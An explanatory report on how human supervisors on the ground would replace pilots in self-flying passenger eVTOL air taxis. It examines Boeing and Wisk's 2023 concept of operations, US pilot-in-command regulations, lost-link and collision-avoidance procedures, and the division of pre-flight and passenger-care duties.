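# Human Roles in Supervising Passenger Aircraft That Fly Without Pilots

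## The duties of a pilot, and who could hold them when none is aboard

An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Several companies are developing small eVTOLs as air taxis for trips in and around cities, and some plan to carry passengers with no pilot aboard. Someone must still accept the flight, check the aircraft, brief the passengers, talk to air traffic control, order a diversion if the destination closes, and take responsibility for the result. On a small aircraft today, the pilot does nearly all of this, so the law on pilots is a good list of the duties that other people, or machines, would have to take over.

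Boeing and its subsidiary Wisk set out a detailed plan for such a service in *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023). The aircraft would carry four to six passengers and typically fly 30 to 60 nautical miles (about 55 to 110 kilometers) at 110 to 120 knots, between 1,200 and 4,000 feet above the ground. A concept of operations is a non-binding description of how people would use a planned system and who would do what. The companies plan to have a pilot aboard until 2028, a person on the ground watching up to three aircraft from 2028 to 2032, and a person on the ground watching many after 2032. Cost is a large part of the reason for removing the pilot. The aircraft would no longer carry the weight of a crew, the company would no longer pay for one, and Boeing and Wisk expect fares to fall.

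Boeing and Wisk revised their plan to align with version 2.0 of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concept of operations for urban air mobility, the industry's term for this kind of flying. The main change was a move to published routes and procedures that work with today's air traffic management. If that system stays as it is, controllers will still expect somebody to file a flight plan, accept a clearance and answer when they call.

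### Pilot aboard, remote pilot, supervisor

The words "uncrewed", "pilotless" and "drone" indicate who is absent from an aircraft but not who controls it, so they can fit very different arrangements.

In a piloted aircraft the pilot sits at the controls, even if an autopilot does much of the steering. A remote pilot flies the aircraft from a ground station, and international and European rules have special provisions for such pilots. A self-flying aircraft steers itself while a supervisor on the ground watches it and can give it orders, such as to land somewhere else. The Boeing and Wisk aircraft is self-flying. The companies write that the supervisor "will not function as a remote pilot" and that nobody on the ground will handle the aircraft's stability. Both remotely piloted and self-flying aircraft may carry passengers.

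One difference between remotely piloted and self-flying aircraft is what happens when the command link, the data connection to the ground, fails. A remotely piloted aircraft loses its pilot and has to switch to an automatic procedure, while a self-flying aircraft loses its overseer but keeps flying itself. Boeing and Wisk assume that their aircraft could finish the flight safely without the link.

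The line between supervising and flying is not entirely clear. When an air traffic controller tells the aircraft to turn or climb, the supervisor in the Boeing and Wisk plan can command a heading and altitude from the ground station, through an interface the companies compare to the autopilot interface in today's aircraft. Most people would say that a pilot who sets the same heading and altitude on an autopilot in a cockpit is flying. The difference must then lie in how often the supervisor does this and in the fact that the supervisor has no stick to take over.

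### What US law asks of the pilot in command

The American rules are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 1 defines terms, Part 91 sets the general rules for operating aircraft, and Part 135 adds rules for charter and small commuter companies. Boeing and Wisk expect the companies that run their air taxis to operate under Part 135 or Part 121, which covers the larger airlines. The wording below comes from eCFR's *Title 14*, the government's continuously updated online text, as it stood between June and August 2026.

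Section 1.1 of the code, in eCFR, defines the pilot in command as the person who has final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight, who has been designated pilot in command before or during the flight, and who holds the appropriate category, class and type rating, "if appropriate". A rating is an entry on a pilot's certificate that covers a kind of aircraft or, for a type rating, a particular model. The definition does not require this person to be aboard or to handle the controls. The code also defines "person" broadly enough to include a company, though the condition about ratings seems to fit only an individual.

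The pilot's duties are scattered over many sections of the law. To compare different kinds of flight, it helps to group these duties into flying, deciding, checking, caring for passengers, speaking to air traffic control, and answering for the outcome. The law does not use these groups, and some rules fall under two of them.

Federal rules already let an autopilot replace one of the two pilots on some small charter aircraft. Under section 135.115, in eCFR, only a qualified pilot employed by the company may handle the controls, apart from an FAA safety representative who has the pilot's permission. A charter flight that carries passengers under instrument flight rules, the rules for flying on instruments and under a controller's clearance, also needs a second pilot "in the aircraft". Section 135.105 lets the company use an autopilot instead if the FAA approves. The autopilot must be able to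 keep the aircraft in flight and maneuver it about all three axes, and the company must show that it can operate safely this way. Aircraft with ten or more passenger seats still need the second pilot, and the section gives no way to replace the pilot in command on an aircraft of any size.

The pilot starts making decisions before takeoff. Section 91.103, in the eCFR, requires the pilot in command to become familiar with "all available information" about the flight. For any flight, this includes runway lengths and the aircraft's takeoff and landing distances. For a flight under instrument rules, or one that leaves the vicinity of an airport, it also includes weather reports and forecasts, fuel, known traffic delays, and the alternatives if the pilot cannot complete the flight as planned. During the flight, section 91.3 makes the pilot in command "the final authority" as to the aircraft's operation.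 In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any rule of Part 91 as far as the emergency demands. Using this power takes judgment, because someone has to recognize the emergency and decide how far to depart from the rules.

Section 91.7 forbids anyone, including the company, to operate an aircraft that is not airworthy. But the pilot in command specifically must check whether the aircraft is in condition for safe flight, from the inspection on the ground until landing, and must discontinue the flight if a mechanical, electrical or structural fault makes it unairworthy.

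The eCFR gives the pilot most room to delegate in caring for passengers. Section 135.117 requires the pilot in command to ensure that all passengers have had an oral briefing before each takeoff. The briefing covers smoking, seat belts, seat backs, doors and emergency exits, survival equipment and fire extinguishers, and on some flights also oxygen or what to do after landing on water. A passenger who may need help to reach an exit must also be briefed on evacuation. In an aircraft for 19 passengers or fewer, the briefing may instead be given by another crew member, by a qualified person whom the company designates and the FAA approves, or by an approved recording.

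Other parts of passenger care are harder to replace with a recording. The company must carry a flight attendant only if the aircraft has more than 19 passenger seats, so on a small aircraft the pilot may be the only crew member. Under section 135.123, the company must assign each required crew member a task for an emergency or evacuation. Section 91.17 bars pilots from letting a person who appears intoxicated travel, except in an emergency or if the person is a medical patient under proper care, so somebody has to look at the passengers as they board.

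A pilot must listen to air traffic controllers and follow their instructions as well as talk to them. Under section 91.123, a pilot in command may not deviate from a clearance without an amended one, except in an emergency or to follow an alert from the collision avoidance system. A pilot who deviates for either reason must tell controllers as soon as possible, and one who is unsure what a clearance means must ask at once. In the airspace around an airport with a control tower, whoever operates the aircraft must maintain two-way radio contact.

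Someone must still answer for the outcome of a flight when other people or machines have done everything else. The pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft. The FAA may ask a pilot in command who broke a rule in an emergency for a written report, and controllers who gave the flight priority in an emergency may ask for a detailed report within 48 hours. Under section 135.109, the company must designate a pilot in command for each flight.

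An ordinary charter flight, with one pilot, an approved autopilot and a handful of passengers, looks like this:

| Duty | Who holds it | What others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Pilot in command | An approved autopilot may take the place of a second pilot |
| Deciding | Pilot in command | Controllers issue clearances, which bind the pilot outside an emergency or a collision alert |
| Checking the aircraft | Pilot in command | The company, too, may not operate an unairworthy aircraft |
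| Caring for passengers | Pilot in command | An approved person or a recording may give the briefing |
| Speaking to air traffic control | Pilot in command | On a flight with two pilots, the other may handle the radio |
| Answering for the outcome | Pilot in command | The company chooses the pilot in command |

In the middle column, one person holds every duty and has both the information and the means to carry it out. For example, the pilot who must judge whether a noise matters can hear the noise. Any plan for flying without a pilot aboard puts different names in that column, so one person could have a duty while someone else, or a machine, has the means to carry it out.

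### Which duties could move to the ground

Read literally, much of the law could apply to a pilot in command on the ground, who can study the weather, hold final authority, make sure that a colleague has briefed the passengers, and write a report to the FAA. Other rules were clearly written for pilots in a cockpit. The second pilot on an instrument flight must be "in the aircraft". Section 91.105 requires flight crew to keep their seat belts fastened at their stations, which would make little sense for someone in an office. Section 91.113 requires everyone who operates an aircraft to be vigilant so as to "see and avoid" others, and Boeing and Wisk acknowledge that its drafters assumed a pilot aboard. They propose equipment that detects other traffic and keeps the aircraft clear of it.

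A less obvious difficulty is that section 135.109 requires the pilot in command whom the company designates to remain pilot in command "at all times during that flight". Boeing and Wisk foresee that supervisors may hand over aircraft to one another, for example at a shift change, or when one aircraft has an emergency and its supervisor needs to hand off the others. If the supervisor is the pilot in command, a handover in flight appears to conflict with the rule. The companies say only that such procedures would need the regulator's approval. An exemption or a small amendment might be enough. A flight of half an hour or less will seldom span a shift change, but emergency handovers are harder to plan around.

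The pilot in command must hold a pilot certificate of some kind to fly in the busiest controlled airspace, around the largest airports, and the Boeing and Wisk plan includes flights there. The companies also write that their flights will be capable of meeting the existing "definition of a pilot" and the existing pilot responsibilities. This can be true even if, as stated, the supervisor is not a remote pilot, because the law treats a pilot in command as someone with authority and responsibility, while in ordinary speech a pilot is someone who flies. A supervisor could therefore be the pilot in command without flying the aircraft, and much of the later dispute over the title comes from this difference in meaning.

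### Within, on and over the loop

Engineers describe how much a person takes part in what an automatic system does by placing the human "within", "on" or "over" the loop. The loop is the cycle in which the system senses, decides and acts. These terms appear throughout the writing on pilotless flight, but they are less reliable than they seem.

Boeing and Wisk define the terms for their own use in the detailed version of their plan. With a human within the loop, the system follows a fixed and predictable sequence of tasks. A person must start it and supervise it directly, and may interrupt it. With a human on the loop, the system selects from a finite set of tasks to reach a given objective. It needs no direct supervision, though a person may intervene. With a human over the loop, the system determines its own course of tasks "without the possibility of human intervention".

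The companies then assign a term to each kind of work the aircraft does. Keeping the aircraft stable is "over the loop", since no person could correct it from the ground. Handling an emergency is "on the loop". For example, the aircraft might pick the best emergency landing site for the energy left in its battery while a person supervises. Following the planned route is "within the loop" under the companies' definitions, because the route is a fixed sequence that somebody approved and started. The most routine part of the flight therefore has the closest human involvement.

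Boeing does not use "on the loop" and "over the loop" consistently. Its shorter summary of the same plan describes a "human-over-the-loop" supervisory station that will be "the final authority for flight execution", but under the detailed definition a person over the loop cannot intervene and so has no authority over how the flight goes. The detailed version also contradicts itself. It places the supervisor over the loop when the aircraft changes speed or path to avoid other traffic or a hazard at the landing site. Yet it also states that the supervisor can intervene, but does not have to, when the aircraft avoids hazards, which by its own definitions is on the loop. Conversely, it places the supervisor "on the loop" while the aircraft tries to regain a lost link, although under the plan a supervisor cannot override an aircraft that has lost its link.

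Part of the trouble is probably the word "over", which can mean outside and above the process, as in the detailed definition, or in charge of it, as in the summary. The definitions also tie how freely the machine chooses its actions to whether a person can stop it, although one doesn't determine the other. A machine might choose its own course entirely and still land when ordered to. Another might follow a rigid script that nobody can interrupt, which is roughly the condition of the Boeing and Wisk aircraft after its link has failed.

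The meaning of "over the loop" matters a great deal for whoever is to be pilot in command, because Section 91.3 gives that person both final authority and direct responsibility. A supervisor who is over the loop in the summary's sense could have both, but one who fits the detailed definition would be responsible for something that nobody on the ground could change.

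## Wisk's supervisor on the ground, followed through one flight

Boeing owned Wisk when the two companies published their plan in 2023. Archer Aviation, a California company developing its own air taxi, completed its purchase of Wisk on December 1, 2026, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026). The 2023 plan describes the supervisor's work step by step, but it is now less certain that anyone will follow it as written.

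### The aircraft and its new owner

Wisk began in 2019 as a joint venture between Boeing and Google co-founder Larry Page's company Kitty Hawk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Archer Aviation to acquire Boeing’s automated air taxi effort* (2026). Boeing invested $450 million in Wisk in 2022. It took full ownership in 2023, as Browning (2026) reports in *Archer completes acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu and SkyGrid*.

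Wisk has flown six generations of eVTOL. The latest, Generation 6 (Gen 6), carries four passengers, and Wisk has applied to the FAA for a type certificate, the agency's approval of an aircraft's design. The first Gen 6 flew in December 2025 at Hollister, California, where it took off vertically, hovered and performed some stabilized maneuvers, according to Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026). A second Gen 6 has since flown, but at that point Wisk had yet to test the transition from hovering to flying on the wing, as Ryan reports in *Second Wisk Gen 6 Aircraft Begins Flight Testing*.

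The 2023 plan has supervisors on the ground starting to replace pilots aboard in 2028, which now looks early. No eVTOL had an FAA type certificate by December 1, 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). In October 2026 Wisk opened a vertiport (a site where eVTOLs land, charge and exchange passengers) at Hollister. According to a city filing cited in AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026), a helicopter with a pilot aboard will use the pad first. Gen 6 aircraft will then hover there and try harder maneuvers, in phases that run to early 2028.

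Wisk also takes part in a federal trial program that lets manufacturers and state governments fly real missions before the FAA has certified the aircraft. It is a partner in the Texas project and plans to introduce the Gen 6 only in the last of three phases. Wisk expects the flights to give the FAA data on several regulatory gaps, including pilot certification, and to help define the roles of remote supervisors. The supervisor's legal status was therefore still unsettled in 2026.

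The sale adds another uncertainty, because Archer now has two air taxis in development, Midnight and Wisk's Gen 6, and might continue both or move Wisk's automation into Midnight. Archer (2026) expects Wisk's technology to speed up work on Midnight and two other aircraft, Halo and Thunder, and plans to merge overlapping functions. Boeing said in *Archer to Shape Physical AI Future of Aerospace and Defense* (2026) that it wanted to focus its investments on its core businesses while keeping access to Wisk's technology for its own aircraft. The plan still has a backer in Brian Yutko, who signed its 2023 foreword as Wisk's chief executive and now holds Boeing's seat on Archer's board.

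### From mission intent to takeoff

Suppose a passenger books a flight of 40 nautical miles between two vertiports, which takes about 20 minutes at 120 knots. Boeing and Wisk divide a flight like this into 20 steps, and the supervisor first appears in the sixth.

The fleet manager, who does the job of an airline's dispatcher, first plans and schedules the flight. Fleet managers and supervisors work in a fleet operations center on the ground. Starting from forecasts of passenger demand, the fleet manager writes a mission intent for each flight. This document contains much more than a flight plan. It gives the route and the times at which the aircraft should reach each part of it, the weather, the predicted energy use and reserves, the alternate landing sites, and the aircraft, gates and staff for the flight.

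The alternate sites can be other vertiports with room to spare, emergency landing zones along the route, or surveyed open ground such as a golf course. An electric aircraft cannot hover or detour for long, so the fleet manager also reserves the landing area at the destination. The manager files the flight plan with air traffic control, and a service company reserves radio frequencies for the command link. Shortly before departure, the fleet manager adds the latest weather forecast and checks for new conflicts. Controllers then approve the flight plan.

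The mission intent then goes to the supervisor, who reviews it and accepts or rejects it. Boeing and Wisk call this person a multi-vehicle supervisor because he or she will watch up to three aircraft. A supervisor who accepts the mission intent becomes responsible for "the operation and safety of the aircraft" and has final authority over changes to the mission intent. In their step-by-step account, Boeing and Wisk call this accepting "legal responsibility". The fleet manager who wrote the plan does not take on that responsibility and can afterwards only propose changes.

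Rejecting the plan is probably the supervisor's greatest power, since it is the least disruptive to use because the aircraft is still on the ground and no automatic procedure has started. Boeing and Wisk do not describe what happens after a rejection. Presumably the fleet manager writes a new plan or the flight is cancelled.

How useful this power is depends on how carefully the supervisor can read the mission intent. Boeing and Wisk quote the federal rule on "all available information" when they list its contents, but in their account of the flight, the supervisor reviews only "the main details". There may be little time for more. If each aircraft flies for 20 minutes and then spends 10 minutes on the ground, a supervisor with three aircraft receives a new mission intent every 10 minutes on average, while watching the flights already in the air. Software could do much of the checking, but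 then the supervisor would be relying on the software as well as on the fleet manager's judgment.

After accepting, the supervisor uploads the mission intent to the aircraft. The ground crew then load the aircraft and finish their checks, so the supervisor is responsible for it before anyone has declared it ready, but can still hold it on the ground. Once the ground crew report that it is ready, the supervisor arranges for them to tow it to the takeoff area and asks controllers for a clearance that covers the takeoff and the whole route. Controllers reconfirm this clearance when the aircraft enters another controller's airspace.

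The supervisor then sends a takeoff authorization, and the aircraft takes off by itself within its time window. If it misses the window, the fleet manager, the vertiport manager and air traffic control agree on a new one, and the supervisor updates the mission intent.

### Monitoring, landing and the final report

During the cruise, the supervisor watches the aircraft's position, its energy, the winds and the surrounding traffic. Software compares the flight with the plan and alerts the supervisor when, for example, a headwind makes the aircraft late enough to disturb other traffic. Boeing and Wisk want this software because "people are poor at simple monitoring functions", yet their plan turns the pilot into a monitor. In practice, the supervisor would depend on the automation to show when it needs attention.

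The aircraft and the supervisor's workstation both keep checking that the aircraft has enough energy to reach an alternate landing site. If the projection shows that the aircraft can no longer reach its destination safely, it diverts. The supervisor may ask controllers for a different speed or path, and must carry out any change they order.

Before the approach, the supervisor, the vertiport manager and the controllers confirm that the landing slot is still valid and that no unexpected traffic is near. If the clearance or the landing instructions do not come, the supervisor decides whether the aircraft should hold, arrive later or go elsewhere. If the landing area is clear, the supervisor checks the systems one last time and lets the automatic landing go ahead. The aircraft detects the touchdown and switches off its motors.

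The supervisor then tells the ground crew and the fleet manager that the aircraft has landed, and checks with the ground crew that it is safe to approach. After the final checks, the fleet manager receives a mission report. The supervisor then disconnects the command link, which under the plan ends the supervisor's responsibility for the aircraft. That responsibility began when the supervisor accepted a file, so it lasts much longer than the 20 minutes in the air.

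### What the supervisor can order

Most of the orders in the table come from the 2023 plan. The order for an immediate precautionary landing comes from Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation*, an undated article about the supervisor's job.

| Order | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Takeoff | The aircraft chooses the moment within its time window |
| New route | The supervisor chooses from routes in a database or approves a new mission intent |
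| Change of speed | Controllers must approve it |
| Heading and altitude | Mainly to follow a controller's instruction |
| Holding or a later arrival | When the clearance or landing instructions do not come |
| Diversion | To an alternate landing site |
| Immediate precautionary landing | The aircraft carries out the landing |
| Override of an automatic emergency procedure | Only while the command link works |

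Wisk writes that its system has no "stick and rudder pedals" and that the supervisor cannot take direct control and fly the aircraft remotely. Every order in the table goes to the automation, which works out how to move the aircraft. A supervisor who saw the aircraft wobble in a gust could order it to land but could not steady it by hand.

When the supervisor orders the aircraft to land, it still makes some choices itself, and in an emergency these may include the landing site. The supervisor could override that choice if the link is working, but would need to know of a better site and have time to send the order.

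### How close this is to flying by autopilot

A supervisor who enters the heading and altitude a controller asks for does much the same as a pilot who sets them on an autopilot. From that minute of the flight alone, it is hard to say why we consider the pilot to be flying the aircraft but not the supervisor.

Boeing and Wisk partly concede that work such as entering headings is more demanding than watching a flight go to plan. They suggest that giving a supervisor fewer aircraft during this work may help keep tasks from piling up.

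One difference from airline flying is how often controllers change an aircraft's path. An airline pilot may follow several headings from controllers on a single approach. Boeing and Wisk expect most of their flights to follow published routes that keep them away from other traffic, with agreements in place so that controllers seldom need to intervene. Most changes would then reach the aircraft as a complete new mission intent.

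Another difference is what happens if no further order comes. An autopilot holding a heading will generally keep holding it until the pilot chooses something else. The Wisk aircraft is meant to keep what the companies call a "closed loop" trajectory during such changes, in case the link fails or the energy runs low. This seems to mean that it always has a path to a landing, wherever the last order has taken it.

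The most important difference between the supervisor and a cockpit pilot is that the supervisor can't fly the aircraft by hand when the automation goes wrong. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot and take over, but the supervisor can only send another order to the same automation. The supervisor also can't look out a window or feel the aircraft move, and has only the data that arrives over the link.

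Wisk presents its system as an extension of the autopilot. It writes that computers already perform about 93 percent of the functions on a commercial airliner and that Wisk takes this a step further. It does not explain how the functions were counted. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how important those functions are, and the remaining 7 percent may include the ones that save the flight when the computers fail.

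### When the command link fails

Boeing and Wisk describe the lost-link procedure in some detail. Suppose that the link fails ten minutes into the flight.

1. The aircraft enters a stored lost-link mode and tries to regain the connection.
2. It continues along its planned route, under the last clearance it received from air traffic control.
3. If it cannot regain the link, it sets its transponder, the device that identifies it to controllers, to 7400, the code for a lost link.
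4. The supervisor informs controllers by a second means of communication and verifies that the aircraft is sending the code.
5. Controllers start their own lost-link procedures, and vertiport managers help to make sure that landing sites are available along the route.
6. The aircraft completes the flight and lands. If something else fails on the way, it follows stored emergency procedures.

The supervisor needs the second means of communication in step 4 because losing the command link can also cut off the ordinary voice channel. Where controllers and supervisors cannot yet talk over a ground network, the supervisor's voice travels over the command link to the aircraft, and the aircraft's radio sends it on to the controller. Boeing and Wisk do not say what the second means is, but a telephone line would be an obvious choice.

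The aircraft can continue without a new clearance because controllers cleared the whole route before takeoff. On a normal flight, the supervisor makes a final check before landing and can send the aircraft elsewhere if the landing area is not clear. With the link down, the supervisor can't do this, so the aircraft has to rely on equipment that detects hazards at the landing site. The companies write that this equipment may be aboard, on the ground or both, and any part on the ground would need its own way to communicate with the aircraft.

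The supervisor now has no authority over the aircraft, because the plan lets a supervisor override an aircraft's intended flight "unless an aircraft has lost its C2 link" (its command and control link). The supervisor can still inform controllers, who can keep traffic away, and the vertiport manager, who can keep the landing area free. The supervisor's responsibility seems to continue, since Boeing and Wisk want supervisors to remain responsible through all phases of flight, until they disconnect the link on purpose after the final report.

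Boeing and Wisk write that a lost link would be very rare and would make the wider network less efficient but not threaten lives. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the aircraft has enough automation aboard to finish the flight safely. But if a passenger became seriously ill during those last ten minutes, nobody on the ground could order the aircraft to land sooner. Passengers are to have a help button that can start emergency procedures, but the companies do not say whether it would do so without the link.

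Wisk's current description, in *How Autonomous Flight Works*, is that logic aboard the aircraft carries out "safe landing procedures if communication drops". This might be a shorter description of the 2023 procedure, which also ends in a landing, or it could mean that the aircraft lands earlier, at the nearest suitable site. Controllers would need to know which, because they have to predict where an aircraft will go when nobody can direct it.

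### When another aircraft comes too close

The supervisor does not decide on a collision-avoidance maneuver, even when the link is working perfectly. The equipment that detects other traffic may be aboard the aircraft or on the ground. While the other aircraft is far away, the supervisor sees it on the display and has time to ask controllers for a new path or speed.

If the two aircraft get dangerously close, the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to maneuver out of the way. Airliner pilots carry out such advisories themselves, but the Wisk aircraft is meant to do so automatically, without the supervisor's approval. Afterwards it returns to its course by itself or when the supervisor orders it to. The rules require a pilot in command to tell controllers that the aircraft has left its clearance. On a Wisk flight the supervisor would do this, since the supervisor is the one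 who talks to controllers.

Boeing and Wisk leave the supervisor the option to intervene, which preserves some formal authority, but the supervisor probably could not use it well. The supervisor would have to notice the conflict, understand it and send a different order before the aircraft finished its maneuver, and a mistaken order could cause the collision that the system was about to prevent. The supervisor's authority is useful before the advisory, to move the aircraft away early, and after it, to decide how the flight continues.

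The two emergencies could also happen at once. The plan allows operators to detect traffic from the ground. If the warning then travels to the aircraft over the command link, losing the link would cut the aircraft off from both the supervisor and the warning. Detection equipment aboard the aircraft avoids this problem, but it adds weight and uses power, both of which the companies list among the design considerations.

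### Why the supervisor has no stick

Wisk explains that the aircraft handles "high-frequency and time-sensitive tasks" so that the person can concentrate on complex tasks that come up less often. Computers are better than people at making the constant small corrections that keep an eVTOL stable, but a person may be better at deciding whether to continue toward a vertiport that might close soon.

An aircraft that needed a person to steer it would also be in danger whenever its link to the ground failed. One person cannot steer three aircraft by hand, and paying one person per aircraft would remove much of the saving that Boeing and Wisk expect from flying without a pilot aboard.

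None of this rules out a stick as a backup for situations that the automation's designers did not foresee. But a backup might make things worse, because the supervisor would have to take over suddenly and from a distance, after hours of watching screens and perhaps with two other aircraft to look after. Supervisors would need regular practice at flying by hand to do this well, which would turn the job back into that of a remote pilot. Without the backup, though, Wisk would have to persuade the FAA that the automation can cope with every failure for which a pilot would otherwise take over.

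It also raises an objection about fairness, because the supervisor accepts legal responsibility for the whole flight and might have to answer for a crash that no one on the ground could have prevented, such as one after a failure of the stability control.

One reply is that pilots already accept responsibility for aircraft that can fail in ways they cannot correct. If a wing breaks off because of a hidden manufacturing fault, the pilot is still the pilot in command, but few people would blame them for the crash. On this view, the supervisor is responsible for their decisions, such as accepting a flight into bad weather or ignoring a warning, while the manufacturer and the company that runs the flights are responsible for the aircraft.

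This seems fair, but the 2023 plan does not say it. The plan makes the supervisor responsible for the whole flight, including functions the supervisor cannot control. The comparison with pilots is also weaker than it looks. A pilot can at least try to save a failing aircraft, and investigators can judge the attempt. By accepting the mission intent, the supervisor has already left many of those attempts to software. The objection therefore applies mostly to the broad wording of the responsibility, and it would be much weaker if the rules stated which failures the supervisor answers for.

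### Who could do the job

Wisk has not settled what qualifications a supervisor needs, including whether the person should be a commercial pilot, an air traffic controller or both. It intends to propose requirements to the FAA, which would make the final decision. The 2023 plan does not list qualifications for supervisors, although it calls for training and certification for the ground crew who judge whether the aircraft is fit to fly.

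Wisk has tested its supervisor interface with both pilots and non-pilots to find out what the job requires. One round examined how a supervisor with several aircraft copes when air traffic controllers order several changes to the flight plans. Wisk writes that some changes to the interface and procedures improved performance significantly and others only moderately, but its article does not include the figures. The article also does not compare pilots' and non-pilots' results, which would be the most useful evidence on whether a supervisor needs to have been a pilot.

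Wisk hopes to open the supervisor's job to people who cannot get the medical certification required to fly. It gives the example of a person in a wheelchair, who it says would not qualify to fly a commercial airliner but could work as a supervisor. The example makes sense for physical abilities, because a supervisor does not have to push pedals or evacuate a cabin.

Medical rules for pilots also guard against sudden illness, which remains a risk on the ground. A supervisor who collapsed would leave up to three aircraft without anyone watching them. The consequences would probably be milder than in a cockpit with one pilot, because the aircraft would keep flying themselves and a colleague in the same room could step in. That may justify a lighter medical standard, but Wisk has not proposed one in the article. If the FAA requires an ordinary commercial pilot certificate with the usual medical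 examination, the people Wisk wants to bring in could be excluded again.

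## Pre-flight checks and care of passengers in the Boeing and Wisk plan

Supervisors will work in a fleet operations center and may never see the aircraft they are responsible for. A charter pilot can walk around the aircraft before a flight, stow the bags, show the passengers how the door opens and check their seat belts. In the Boeing and Wisk plan, the ground crew looks after the aircraft and the passenger hospitality staff look after the passengers, while the supervisor only verifies that they have done this work.

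### The checks in order

The ground crew are employees or contractors of the company that runs the flights. They determine whether the aircraft is airworthy because the supervisor is elsewhere, and they need training and a certificate to do so. Boeing and Wisk do not say what kind of certificate, or whether a licensed mechanic would already qualify.

Wisk's *Ensuring Passenger Safety* (2025) gives the newest account of the crew's work. The crew start the day by inspecting the vertiport's equipment, such as chargers, tugs, boarding stairs and lifting devices. At the start of each shift, they hear about the flight schedule, the weather, and any faults or changed procedures. They inspect the aircraft before each departure and report any defect to the fleet operations center immediately. The table combines this account with the 2023 plan.

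| Check | Who performs it | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiport equipment, at the start of the day | Ground crew | Nobody named |
| Structure, propulsion, battery, cabin and seat belts | Ground crew | Supervisor |
| Battery charge and system tests | Ground crew and automatic tests | Supervisor |
| Bookings, security and passengers' weight | Hospitality staff at the vertiport | Nobody named |
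| Safety briefing | Hospitality staff, usually with a video | Ground crew, then the supervisor |
| Passengers and cargo secured | Ground crew | Supervisor |
| Weight and balance after loading | Ground crew | Supervisor |
| Takeoff area clear of hazards | Ground crew | Vertiport manager, who authorizes movement there |

The supervisor appears so often in the last column because supervisors have a general duty to see that "all required preflight tasks" are complete. Boeing and Wisk name only some of these tasks, including the battery check, the system tests and the safety briefing.

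The crew will have little time because recharging takes only about 15 minutes, according to Wisk's *Your Questions, Answered*, an undated list of questions from the public. An aircraft that waits much longer at the gate is not earning money.

Weight matters more on this aircraft than on an airliner. The Gen 6 can carry 900 pounds (408 kilograms), or 225 pounds for each of four passengers, including luggage, according to an older Wisk list, *You Have Questions, We Have Answers*. Wisk expects this to be enough "in most situations", so on some flights the staff would have to leave a bag or a person behind. The limit can also be lower on some flights, for example on a hot day, and the fleet manager records each flight's limit in the mission intent.

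Hospitality staff weigh the passengers on arrival, and the ground crew check the total weight and its balance once everyone is aboard. Balance depends on who sits where, so two passengers who swapped seats after the check could change it, and Boeing and Wisk do not say who would notice.

### What the supervisor can verify

Wisk's description of its checks as a "robust system of redundancy and oversight" fits some items better than others. The supervisor's workstation displays the battery's remaining energy and the health of the aircraft's systems, so the supervisor can check these without relying on the ground crew. But the supervisor has only the ground crew's word that someone has checked for frayed seat belts or loose suitcases.

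Airline pilots often walk around an aircraft that mechanics have already inspected, and may find something the mechanics missed. A supervisor who only confirms that an inspection took place can catch a forgotten inspection but not a careless one. Photographs of the aircraft, or a second crew member who repeats the most important checks, would help catch careless inspections, but Boeing and Wisk propose neither.

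The order of the steps is also awkward, because in the flow chart of Boeing's shorter summary, the "visual inspection" comes only after the supervisor has accepted the flight plan. *From Autonomy Lab to Fleet Operations* (2024), a later Wisk poster about the company's flight simulations, shows a more cautious order, in which staff at a post for maintenance between flights validate the mission before the supervisor accepts it. Wisk doesn't explain what they look at. Further checks still follow the acceptance, presumably including the ones that need passengers aboard.

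Federal law makes the pilot in command responsible for determining whether an aircraft is in condition for safe flight. Wisk writes in its answers to the public that the supervisor "acts as pilot-in-command", but the 2023 plan makes the ground crew responsible for determining airworthiness, which is nearly the same duty. The two assignments could be reconciled if the ground crew judge the aircraft's condition and the supervisor is responsible for relying on their judgment. Pilots already rely on mechanics for anything they cannot see from outside, so this is a smaller change than it may seem, but a pilot can usually also inspect the aircraft in person.

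In practice, either the ground crew or the supervisor could stop a flight, the crew by refusing to declare the aircraft ready and the supervisor by refusing to send it off. Boeing and Wisk do not describe how they would settle a disagreement between the two, or who in the operations center decides whether a reported defect is serious enough to cancel a flight. It would be safest to let either one ground the aircraft without being overruled by the other.

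### Staff at the vertiport and staff on the line

The hospitality staff at the vertiport verify bookings, carry out security and weight checks, give the safety briefing and help people board. After landing they open the doors and direct passengers to their next means of transport. They may work for the company that runs the flights or for a contractor.

The remote hospitality staff sit in the fleet operations center, as the supervisors do. Once passengers are seated, the cabin display takes them through the steps before departure and a member of the hospitality staff introduces themselves. During the flight, the staff respond when a passenger presses the help button. In an emergency, they talk to the passengers and reassure them.

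Boeing and Wisk make both groups responsible for passengers' health during and after an emergency. The remote staff can do this only by talking to passengers and sending help, because they cannot give first aid and there is no crew member aboard who can.

Wisk may since have changed this division of work. Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* lists four human roles: fleet manager, supervisor, hospitality manager and ground crew. The hospitality manager answers calls during the flight and the ground crew help people board, so there is no separate hospitality worker at the vertiport. The 2025 account also has the ground crew manage boarding. A crew that does both jobs has fewer handovers to get wrong, but it has to look after a late passenger and a charging battery at the same time.

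The law now requires pilots to turn away passengers who appear drunk, but neither version clearly gives anyone that duty. Gate staff are the obvious choice, since a remote supervisor cannot smell alcohol on a passenger. They would need the authority to refuse a paying customer and assurance that their employer would support them.

The supervisor will not talk to passengers "except in extreme circumstances", according to Aerospace America's *Wisk shares details of its nearly autonomous concept of operations*. The article, which draws on an interview with Wisk's head of autonomy, Jon Lovegren, gives no example of these. The rule makes sense because a supervisor with three full aircraft would have twelve passengers to talk to as well as air traffic control. But it also means the person with final authority over the flight hears about the cabin secondhand.

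Boeing and Wisk plan for each supervisor to oversee up to three aircraft, but they give no such figure for remote hospitality staff. A few hospitality staff could probably handle a large fleet on an ordinary day. Staffing also has to allow for days when a thunderstorm diverts ten aircraft at once, which could leave 40 passengers worried.

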